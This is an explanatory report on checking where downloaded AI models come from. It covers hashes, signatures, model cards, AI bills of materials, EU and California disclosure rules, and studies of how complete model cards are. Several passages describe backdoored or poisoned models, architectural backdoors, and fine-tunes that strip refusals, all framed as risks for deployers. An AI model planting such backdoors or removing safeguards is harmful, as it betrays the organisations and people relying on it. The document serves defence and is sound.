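# Model cards and integrity guarantees as checks on where an AI model came from before deployment

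## What does it mean to know where an AI model came from?

An AI model's provenance is the record of who published it, which files they published, which earlier models it derives from and how its makers trained it. Provenance matters mostly to organisations that run a model somebody else made. For example, a bank can download a capable language model for free in an afternoon and use it to draft replies to customers within the week. The bank may never have dealt with the people who trained the model or those who later altered it.

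In *Same same but also different*, security guidance from Google, Chuvakin (2025) defines provenance more strictly, as a tamper-proof record of an artifact's origins and modifications. Few published models come with such a record. Usually the publisher provides only a description. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out that readers have to take this description at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying.

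### From the first developer to the deployer

A downloaded model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. There are often billions of them, stored in one or more large files. A few small files come with them, including one that defines the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fill. To train the model, developers run the network over a huge collection of text or images and adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. This first, expensive round of training produces a base model.

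Most developers cannot afford that round and start from existing weights instead. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lists four ways to derive one model from another in its *Model Cards* documentation. Fine-tuning changes the existing weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as medical letters. It costs far less than training a comparable model from scratch, according to *Model Merging* (2026). To make an adapter, the developer leaves the existing weights unchanged, adds relatively few new ones and trains only those. The adapter is therefore a compact file that works only with its parent model.

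Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Its simplest form is a weighted average, as *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent model and 0.6 in the other, an even merge sets it to 0.4. Merging requires no further training and often no special hardware. *Model Merging* reports that roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard are merges. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model can run on smaller machines. A model with 27 billion weights fills about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

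Most of this traffic runs through model hubs, websites that host models for download. Each model sits in a repository, a folder of files under the publisher's account name. One hub, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models in its live catalogue, *Models*, in late October 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from Granite 3.1 through one of those two. A company that deploys one of the 128 relies on that intermediary as much as on IBM.

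Some of the busiest intermediaries mainly repackage other developers' models. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, a community account for quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. In the October catalogue, a quantized version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from an account called ISTA-DASLab, is listed with a figure of 1.38 million, compared with 117,000 for the developer's own repository. The figures are unlabelled but appear to be download counts. If so, the copy was downloaded more than ten times as often as the original.

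Lineage is the part of provenance that concerns a model's ancestors. On Hugging Face, tracing it depends on one line in the model card, the document that describes a model's development, uses, test results and limits. The publisher, or the publisher's upload software, fills in that line, which names only the model's immediate parent. An example in the documentation lists zephyr-7b-beta as the base model, but doesn't list the model from the French company Mistral that Zephyr was fine-tuned from.

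Many cards don't name a parent model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a named parent on 29.6% of 1.92 million models and a list of training datasets on 7.1%. Some models without a named parent really have none, so these figures don't measure how many models have a hidden ancestry. The trees of Laufer and colleagues have the same limit because they include only the families that publishers declare. More than 170,000 models build on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's latest figures.

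### Four questions, and the evidence for each

Asking where a model came from means asking four things:

- Who published this model?
- Are these the exact files they published?
- Which models does it descend from?
- What data and methods trained it?

Chuvakin suggests that security teams start with much the same list of questions. Keeping the questions separate helps because evidence that answers one is often useless for answering another.

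A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a whole file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 scheme. In practice, changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a workable way to construct a different file with the same hash. A downloader who has the publisher's hash from a trusted source can therefore check that their file matches the publisher's by computing its hash and comparing the two.

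A digital signature also links a file to its publisher's key. The publisher holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value and confirm that somebody with the private key signed the file. The check does not establish that the key belongs to the organisation named on the page, which takes further evidence, or that a human was involved. In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, 凤凰网 reports.

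A model's ancestry and training are harder to verify, because a sabotaged file also has a hash and its maker can sign it. The usual evidence for both is the model card, which is the publisher's word. Ancestry and training matter a good deal to a deployer, since someone who modifies a model later can undo what the first developer built in. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable such safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this in July 2026.

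A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a request mentions one particular company, and then leave a security hole. Benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, using a fixed set of test questions and a scoring rule. They are unlikely to catch a backdoor, because the model answers as a clean one would unless a question happens to contain the trigger.

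A buyer can confirm who published a model and still be wrong about what it was built from. In an invented example, a clinic wants a model that summarises referral letters, and a consultancy it has worked with for years publishes one. The consultancy has signed the files, and the model card names Granite as the parent. The clinic's staff check the signature and the hashes, and everything matches. But late in the project, the engineer who built the model had switched to a merged model from an anonymous account because it scored better, and had forgotten to update the card. One parent of that merged model carried a backdoor. The clinic does have the exact files the consultancy published, but the stated ancestry is wrong, and neither the clinic nor the consultancy knows what data went into the weights.

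A model's files can also be genuine when its publisher is an impostor. Suppose someone uploads an untouched copy of Granite under an account name one letter away from IBM's. The hashes match IBM's, so the model has the same ancestry and training as the real Granite, but the impostor can replace the files later.

A customer who uses a model only through a provider's service is less able to check where it came from. They don't have the model's files, so they cannot compute a hash, and they rely on the provider for other information about its origin too.

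### Where a model can be compromised

Software engineers met these problems earlier. A program also passes through many hands on its way to users, along a path called the supply chain. Meiklejohn and colleagues apply this idea to models. Training data correspond roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the outside components it relies on. Training code corresponds to source code, and the training run to the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. The finished model is then uploaded, stored and selected much as a software package is. An attacker can do damage at each point, and a careless insider can do damage at several of them.

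| Point | Software counterpart | What can go wrong | Question at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dependencies | Someone plants harmful examples in a dataset | Data and methods |
| Training code | Source code | Someone alters the training script | Data and methods |
| Training run | Build process | Someone interferes while the run is under way | Data and methods |
| Upload | Publication of a package | Someone with stolen credentials posts altered files | Publisher and exact files |
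| Hub | Package registry | An insider or intruder swaps the stored files | Exact files |
| User's choice | Package selection | The user picks a lookalike | Publisher |

Besides data, developers depend on a training framework, the software library that carries out the computations. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite several demonstrated attacks on two popular frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. A parent model is also a dependency, so the whole table applies again to the parent, and to the parent's parent. Whoever fine-tunes a model may inherit a fault from any of the six points in its history. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a guide from a project that sets security levels for software, treats a program's dependencies in the same recursive way. Casper and colleagues write that models with downloadable weights more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, so a single participant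 can more easily introduce a backdoor, and it is harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice interference with a training run. In SolarWinds, the best-known software case, attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build, according to SLSA. Reading the source code would not have revealed it. Similarly, a developer could honestly publish its list of datasets and its training code, yet release weights that do not correspond to them. Meiklejohn and colleagues know of at least one documented case of a compromised training process. In that case, press reports in October 2024 said that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with training.

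Once a model's weights exist, the danger is that someone will replace them. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger upload files under someone else's name, and Stokel-Walker mentions that AI agents hacked the hub itself earlier in 2026. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a signing tool to address risks during upload and on the hub. They acknowledge that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does or how its makers produced it.

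Some attacks fit more than one row of the table. An architectural backdoor, for example, relies on the layout of the network and needs no change to the weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that an attacker can introduce one by poisoning the training data, compromising the framework or editing the architecture file directly. A deployer who hashes only the large weights file would miss an edit to the architecture file, which is a reason to check the whole repository.

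Users can read a model's name without any cryptography, but the name does not always help them work out where the model came from. One popular entry in the October catalogue had a name of more than a dozen parts, which began "Qwen3.8-27B-TURBO-Fable-Cold-Fusion", went on to "Heretic-Uncensored" and ended in "GGUF". A practised reader might guess that this is a Qwen model that someone has mixed with other material, stripped of its refusals and converted for smaller hardware, but could not tell from the name who did each step or with what data. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the user's choice of model even easier to exploit than an existing model, because attackers have so many ways to persuade people to download theirs, including accounts that imitate well-known organisations.

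AI models are harder to inspect than software. A reviewer can read source code, though slowly, and find the line that steals a password. Chuvakin calls manual review of a model impossible because its behaviour depends on a mass of numbers with no readable meaning, and adds that training often involves ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. A deployer who doubts a model's history therefore cannot verify it by reading the model file, and has to rely more on the record of that history than a software buyer would.

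A publisher who means harm from the start can still sign harmful files with a genuine key and deliver them intact, even if the hub and the user do everything right. SLSA lists the malicious producer as a threat that it does not directly address. Its framework can make bad behaviour in open-source programs easier to discover by forcing it into publicly readable source code, but it offers no solution for closed-source programs. A model may be called "open" because anyone can download its weights, but without the training data and code it is closer to a closed-source program, since there is no source to read.

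## What should a model card say about training data, methods and limitations?

For most downloadable models, the main record of their history is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format, a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

- Model details: who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and whom to contact
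- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses to avoid
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and conditions that could affect performance
- Metrics: how the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures
- Evaluation data: the datasets they tested the model on
- Training data: the datasets they trained it on
- Quantitative analyses: the test results for each group or condition
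- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them
- Caveats and recommendations: any remaining concerns

The proposal was mainly meant to show how well a model works for different groups of people, and had little to do with security. Until then, people had mostly compared models by their scores on a whole test set, as Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. Such a score can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. Commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among others.

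Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to publish separate results for each relevant group, and for combinations such as older men, so that buyers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. Their sample card for a smile detector includes these results, which show that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

The same card mentions that the developers built the detector by fine-tuning a network already trained to recognise faces, but it doesn't name that network or the photos used to train it. None of the suggested prompts in the nine sections is for a parent model or a file hash. Mitchell and colleagues also expect less from the training data section than from any other. They accept that data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, and in that case ask only for basic details, such as how the data divide between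 groups.

Later guidelines on AI ethics have added many items. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 requirements for model documentation, drawn from such guidelines, earlier documentation frameworks and actual cards. Some would help a deployer concerned about security, such as an explanation of the developer's defences against outside threats and the details of any audits. But even a card that covers all nine original sections may not let a reader work out where the model came from. Mitchell and colleagues didn't intend the original list to be exhaustive, so a developer can add what is missing without abandoning the format.

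### Training data

A model card should name each source of training data precisely enough for someone else to find it, giving the name and version of a public dataset, the main websites for scraped text, and the supplier of licensed material. Deployers need this to decide how hard to look for planted examples, since it is easier to plant text in a public wiki that anyone can edit than in a hospital's archive. If someone later finds poisoned examples in a public dataset, deployers can also use the card to decide whether to withdraw their model.

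Collection dates help a deployer decide whether the model is recent enough for the job. A model that answers questions about drug doses is a poor choice if its training data predate the latest guidance. The dates also affect how far the deployer can trust the test scores. If a benchmark appeared online in March and the developer scraped the web until June, the training data may include the answers.

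Developers nearly always filter their data, and the card should give their filtering rule and roughly how much data it removed. Filters can remove too much. A crude filter for sexual content, for instance, could also delete most letters from a sexual health clinic, and a similar clinic would then want to choose another model or train this one further. A deployer who learns that nobody filtered out personal details has to decide whether to screen the model's answers for them.

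If a model was trained on synthetic data, which is material generated by another model, the card should name that other model and its version, because the new model can pick up that model's mistakes. Synthetic data may also create a legal problem, since some developers forbid anyone to train other models on their model's outputs (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024, *The Model Openness Framework*). A company's lawyers may reject a model for that reason alone.

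Known exclusions are the material the developer left out on purpose or could not get. They show the deployer where to focus its own testing. If the card for a medical model states that the data contain no letters about children, a children's hospital knows it must test the model itself or find another one.

### Training methods

The parent model is the most important entry for tracing a model's origin, because the deployer has to investigate the parent's history next. "Based on Granite" is too vague, since IBM has released many Granite models. The card should give the full repository name and the commit identifier, a code for one saved state of the repository. A deployer who hears of a flaw in one version of the parent can then decide at once whether to take its own model offline.

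The parent model's licence may also limit what a deployer can do. White and colleagues report that some people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and release the result under a permissive one such as Apache 2.0, which they have no legal right to do. A company that reads only the newest licence could unknowingly break the older one.

The card should then list the training stages in order. A typical language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, often including refusals, or on people's preferences between answers. Later fine-tuning can undo the refusals, so the order affects which safety tests the deployer should repeat. If the card shows fine-tuning after the last safety test, the earlier test results are weak evidence of how the final model behaves.

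Some developers use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the answers of another model, called the teacher. The teacher influences the new model much as a parent model would, but the new model contains none of the teacher's weights, so the developer's record may be the only sign that a teacher was used. The deployer needs the teacher's name to decide whether to look into its licence and known faults.

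For an adapter, the card should identify the exact parent version the developer trained it on. The deployer has to decide which files to load together, and perhaps nobody has tested the adapter with a different version of the parent. For a merge, the card should list every parent and how much each contributed. A merge of four models has four histories to check, and a deployer may reasonably decide that this is too many.

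Finally, if the publisher converted the model, for example by quantizing it, the card should list the software, its version and the settings used. The deployer can then either trust the converted copy or make its own from the original weights. Publishers often leave out these details. A later section covers other problems that conversion raises.

### Limitations and test results

Many model cards include a warning such as "the model may produce inaccurate output", which doesn't help anyone make a decision because it is true of every model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warnings specific enough to act on, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

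A model card should separate uses that the developer tested and found unsuitable from uses that nobody has tested. A deployer can rule out the unsuitable uses, but an untested use might work, so the deployer has to decide whether it is worth testing. The developer should also record how often known failures happen and in what circumstances, so that the deployer can decide where a person should check the model's work.

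Test results should come with the hashes of the files that the developer tested. A repository may hold several versions of a model, and a publisher can replace files after testing them. Without hashes, a deployer can only guess whether the published scores apply to the files it will run. Mitchell and colleagues describe a detector of toxic comments whose first version performed badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better. They recommend a new card for each release.

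### A vague entry, rewritten

Take the invented consultancy from the previous section, whose engineer forgot to update the card after switching to a merged model. The card might have read like this:

> ReferralSum is a fine-tuned Granite model. We trained it on a large, carefully curated set of referral letters, using industry-standard methods. It is 91% accurate. As with any AI model, users should check important outputs.

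A clinic can't check any of this because it doesn't know which Granite model to look up, who wrote the letters or what the model got right 91% of the time. The clinic could use the version below, in which every name and number except Granite is invented.

| Part of the card | Rewritten entry | What the clinic can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | harbour-ml/med-blend-8b, commit 7c41e09, from an anonymous account. Its card describes an even merge of Granite 3.1 8B Instruct and a medical fine-tune of it. We don't know what data the fine-tune used. | Read the parent's card at that commit, and decide whether to accept an unknown ancestor |
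| Training data | 18,400 real letters from two hospital groups, written from January 2022 to June 2025, and 6,000 synthetic letters that Larkspur 2 generated in February 2026 | Ask the hospital groups to confirm that they supplied the letters |
| Filtering and exclusions | We removed names, addresses and duplicates. There are no psychiatric letters and none about children. | Test the model on some of its own letters of these kinds |
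| Training | One round of fine-tuning with an adapter, which we then folded into the weights. Larkspur 2 drafted the example summaries and two nurses corrected them. We ran no safety tests afterwards. | Run safety tests, and read Larkspur's licence |
| Files | 16-bit weights and a 4-bit copy. The file convert.txt lists the software, version and settings for the copy. | Make its own 4-bit copy |
| Test results | On 500 letters that we kept out of training, 455 summaries listed every medicine. We tested only the 16-bit weights, whose hashes are in hashes.txt. | Compare hashes, and ask for the test letters so that it can repeat the test |
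| Known failures | 7 of the 500 summaries left out an allergy. We haven't tried letters longer than four pages. | Have a nurse check allergies against the original letter |

The engineer would probably have caught the mistake while writing this version, because they would have had to open the training script to fill in a commit identifier and would have seen the merged model's name there. The "91%" is the share of summaries that listed every medicine, which is a narrower measure than most readers would assume.

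But the rewritten card makes the model look worse. It tells the clinic about an anonymous ancestor model, the missing safety tests and an untested 4-bit copy, and the clinic may well choose a competitor with a vaguer card. A publisher who expects this has little reason to disclose these details unless customers ask every supplier for them.

A dishonest publisher could also invent every entry in the table. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty, and they recommend using it alongside other tools, such as outside audits. But a precise lie is riskier than a vague one, because one of the hospital groups could deny supplying letters, or the hashes might not match.

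Releasing the materials themselves would allow much fuller checks. White and colleagues argue that developers should publish their datasets, training code and test code with the weights and documentation. Their framework sorts models into three classes by which of 17 components the developer has released and under what licences. The consultancy could hardly publish real patients' letters, but it could release the synthetic ones and the training script.

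### Fields that software can read

On Hugging Face, a card has two parts. Most of it is ordinary text, but at the top is a block of labelled fields that the site's software can read. For the invented model, the block might include these lines:

```
base_model: harbour-ml/med-blend-8b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- example-consultancy/synthetic-letters
```

On Hugging Face, a model card can name the model's parent in one field and the type of relationship in another. The site uses the first field to link the model to its parent, and visitors can search for all the models that list a given parent. The publisher of a merged model lists two or more parents. If the publisher leaves out the type of relationship, the site infers it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, publishers who quantize a model should keep the quantized copy in a separate repository, use these fields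 to link it to the original, and document any difference in performance. Another field holds test scores and can link to the source of each score.

These fields are convenient for searching, but they record less than the rewritten card. The parent field takes a repository name, which stays the same even if the parent's owner uploads different weights. The datasets field takes the names of datasets on Hugging Face, so the private hospital letters can appear only in the text. Publishers can also leave everything blank. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes model cards as recommended but not required, and when Bhat and colleagues studied the site, it did not check a card's content or structure on publication.

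An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, organises this kind of information for software from start to finish. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components and their licences that companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version adds items such as parent models and datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* that the two main formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to include fields for AI. They describe a model card as mainly an account of a model's behaviour and intended use, and an AIBOM as an account of its supply chain.

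The difference between an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and a model card matters most to an organisation that runs many models. Suppose a bank has forty, and researchers announce a backdoor in a popular parent model. If each model has an AIBOM, the bank's security team can search all forty for the parent's name in seconds. With only cards, someone has to read forty documents, which may describe the same parent in different ways. A card is still the better place to explain a model's limitations, such as a tendency to miss allergies in long letters.

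An AIBOM is often no more reliable than the model card it is based on. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects what the repository contains and arranges it in CycloneDX format. It cannot supply what the publisher left out, and the resulting files had many gaps. If the consultancy's card wrongly named Granite as the parent, the AIBOM would too. Some newer tools avoid this by recording the datasets, software and file hashes during the training run and signing the result.

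### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own products. Under *Annex XII*, this documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, is a template for this purpose. Filling it in is one way for a provider to demonstrate compliance. The form covers much of what a provenance check needs, but some of the answers go only to the authorities, and only on request, and the authorities must keep them confidential.

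| Item on the form | For companies that build on the model | For authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Parent models and their versions, if they are general-purpose models already on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Broad types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| General description of how the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data, including any models that generated synthetic data | No | Yes |
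| Main stages and methods of training | No | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash | No | Yes |

The last row is odd because the companies that download the model are the ones who could use the hash every day. A provider can still publish it. A bigger gap for downloadable models is that the code of practice excludes qualifying open-source models unless they pose systemic risks, as Digital Policy Alert notes in *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

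Open-source models do need the second document, a public summary of the training data. Providers must use a set template for it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must list the large public datasets they used and describe their private ones. For scraped material, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The summary must also cover user data and synthetic data.

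This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

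A company that alters someone else's model needs its own summary only if the change is large enough that the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. That summary covers only the data used for the alteration and names the original model. To see all the data, a deployer has to follow the references from one summary to the next, and may be unable to trace the data past a small fine-tune that needed no summary.

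California's law applies to more of the people who modify models. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 3111* (often known by its bill number, AB 2013) has required developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes what it does. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for downloadable models.

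The law's twelve disclosure topics overlap with the data entries recommended above. Developers must disclose the datasets' sources or owners, the collection period, any cleaning, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also disclose whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. But the law doesn't require them to name the parent model or the model that generated the synthetic data. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

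### Why developers withhold details

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California over the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reports in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Popular AI, the company later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also objects on free-speech grounds, because the law compels it to speak about how it builds its product.

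California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

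In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Sokhansanj observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their disclosures without apparent difficulty. This weakens the claim that compliance destroys trade secrets, at least if the state accepts what they posted. But the disclosures were easy to write partly because they are so general. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data across all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, so a deployer couldn't use it to find out whether a particular dataset went into a particular model.

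Copyright gives developers another reason to say little about their training data. The Commission wants its public summary to help copyright holders exercise their rights, so a developer with doubtful sources can expect a detailed list to attract claims. Deployers also have a reason to ask about those sources, since a lawsuit could affect a product they rely on. Researchers who support California in the appeal argue that undisclosed data can conceal copyrighted or illegal material, as well as test questions that inflate a model's scores, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that AI hiring tools have already led to litigation, and that companies using such tools cannot assess their own exposure without some transparency.

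Privacy is a good reason to withhold training data such as the consultancy's hospital letters, but a weak reason to withhold a description of the data. The Commission's template, for instance, requires providers to describe the services from which they took user data, without requiring them to disclose any personal information.

Most of these objections concern data. They don't justify omitting the parent model's name, the file hashes or a list of the files the developer tested, none of which would help a rival assemble a dataset. But a company that charges for its "own" model may not want to name the parent, because customers would learn that it had lightly fine-tuned a model they could have downloaded for free.

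## How complete and how trustworthy are published model cards?

Many publishers on Hugging Face write no model card or leave large parts of the card blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at all 74,970 model repositories that were on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111, or 43%. Those models received 90.5% of all downloads, so most models without a card had few users.

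The researchers then used software to search each card for keywords that mark the usual sections. A training section appeared on 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section on only 17.4% and an evaluation section on 15.4%. Only 32.7% of the training sections, or about a quarter of all cards, discussed the training data. The 100 most downloaded models had fuller cards, with a limitations section on 39% and an evaluation section on 47%. But 89% of those limitations sections included a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production".

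By mid-2026 the site had nearly three million models. Erfan and colleagues took the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used OWASP's tool to make an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each. They counted how many AIBOMs had an entry in each field.

| Field | Share of AIBOMs with an entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
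| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |

The figure for datasets is far above the 7.1% in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, probably because Erfan and colleagues left out models that hardly anyone downloads. They also checked only whether a field had an entry, so a card that lists one of a model's ten datasets counts the same as a card that lists all ten.

The limitations figure is close to the 17.4% from 2022. This suggests little progress in almost four years, although the two studies chose their models differently. Limitations appeared more often for models with other documentation, at 49% for those that had both a paper and a dataset list and 7% for those that had neither.

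### Fields that the software left empty

Seven of the model card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics, were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Erfan and colleagues present these as gaps in documentation but acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may influence which fields appear. It is hard to believe that these sections, which have been part of the standard format since 2018, were blank in every model card.

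Other studies did find this information on cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found test metrics on more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a study that found an ethics section on 16.8% of 61,665 cards. These samples differ from the one Erfan and colleagues used, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but neither is consistent with a rate of zero.

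| Empty field | What other studies found | Likely reason for the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Information about training | A training section on 74.3% of cards (Liang and colleagues) | Mostly the tool |
| Metrics | An evaluation section on 15.4% of cards (Liang and colleagues), metrics on over 90% (Mamirov and colleagues) | The tool, at least in part |
| Intended use | Usage information under 97 different headings (Mamirov and colleagues) | The tool, at least in part |
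| Ethical considerations | An ethics section on 16.8% of cards (cited by Xu and colleagues) | Mostly publishers, partly the tool |
| Explainability | Some mention on about 20% of cards (Mamirov and colleagues) | Mostly publishers, partly the tool |
| Information about application, use of sensitive personal information | No comparable count | Unclear |

The 97 headings help explain the problem. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names on their 100 cards, and software that looks for "Intended use" can easily miss "How to use this model". OWASP itself warns that much of the information on Hugging Face is unstructured. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a field for ethics entries, so the AIBOM format isn't the reason they are missing.

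Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had more than placeholder text. The tool is probably the cause here too, since it is unlikely that so many publishers wrote placeholders themselves. The percentages for limitations and safety may be somewhat low for the same reason. A company that generates an AIBOM for a model it wants to use should therefore check the model card before concluding that something is missing.

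### Training data behind the most popular models

Erfan and colleagues gave every model equal weight. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead weighted models by downloads, which better reflects what people use. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. For each of the 265 weeks, they took the 200 most downloaded models. Models often recurred from week to week, so the sample contained 2,875 distinct models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

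Software often misses what a card contains, so the researchers hired four people with backgrounds in computer science or machine learning to read the documentation. These annotators looked at each model's card and, when necessary, at its paper or code repository. They then gave its training data one of four labels:

- Not disclosed: there is no information about the datasets.
- Partially disclosed: there is only a general description, such as "web data".
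- Disclosed but unavailable: there is a detailed list of sources, but the data are proprietary.
- Disclosed and available: the documentation names the datasets, and all the main ones are public.

| Year of download | Disclosed and available | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| 2025 | 39.8% | 43.1% |

The share of downloads going to models with named, public training data therefore halved. (Longpre and colleagues give the last figure as 39% in their text.) But individual developers didn't necessarily become twice as secretive.

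One reason is that the annotators judged derived models only by the data used to make the new version, so a quantized copy that mentions no new data counted as "not disclosed" even if its parent's data were fully public. Quantized models rose from almost none of the downloads in 2022 and earlier to 12.2% in 2025, so they could explain up to about 12 of the 33 percentage points by which "not disclosed" rose. Other repackaged models could explain some more.

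People also began to download different kinds of models. Until late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were models that turn text into numbers for searching or sorting, such as Google's BERT, whose training data are public. Since then, models that generate text and images have made up a much larger share.

The trend is still bad for deployers, because a popular model is now less likely to come with a list of data that anyone can inspect. It matters least for a quantized copy with a named parent, since the deployer can look up the parent's data.

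### Following the links on a card

Some of the information missing from a model card is in documents the card links to. Xu and colleagues measured how much by auditing documents they collected in August 2026. The audit covered 26 models that can write code, from ten publishers, and 20 topics related to ethical sourcing, such as licences, privacy, wages and energy use. A language model scored each document on each topic from 0, for no mention, to 5, for a statement backed by something an outsider can look up, such as a link or a precise figure. When people scored a sample of 230 cases, their scores matched the language model's exactly about three quarters of the time.

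The cards alone scored 1.77 on average. Adding the linked documents raised the average to 2.82 and cut the share of topics with no evidence from 55% to 34%. Most of the gain came from the publishers' own documents, especially technical papers, that were already referenced in the cards' machine-readable fields. For example, the OWASP tool recorded the link to the paper on OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, but marked the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours.

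Some links led to the wrong document. The cards for two older Qwen models link to code repositories that their owner has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3. A tag on the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 card points to a paper on an earlier DeepSeek model. StarCoder shares an organisation page with its successor, StarCoder2, and the language model attributed a description of StarCoder2's training data to StarCoder. Xu and colleagues found that such errors barely changed the averages, but someone deploying StarCoder who wants to know whether its training code was permissively licensed could get the wrong answer.

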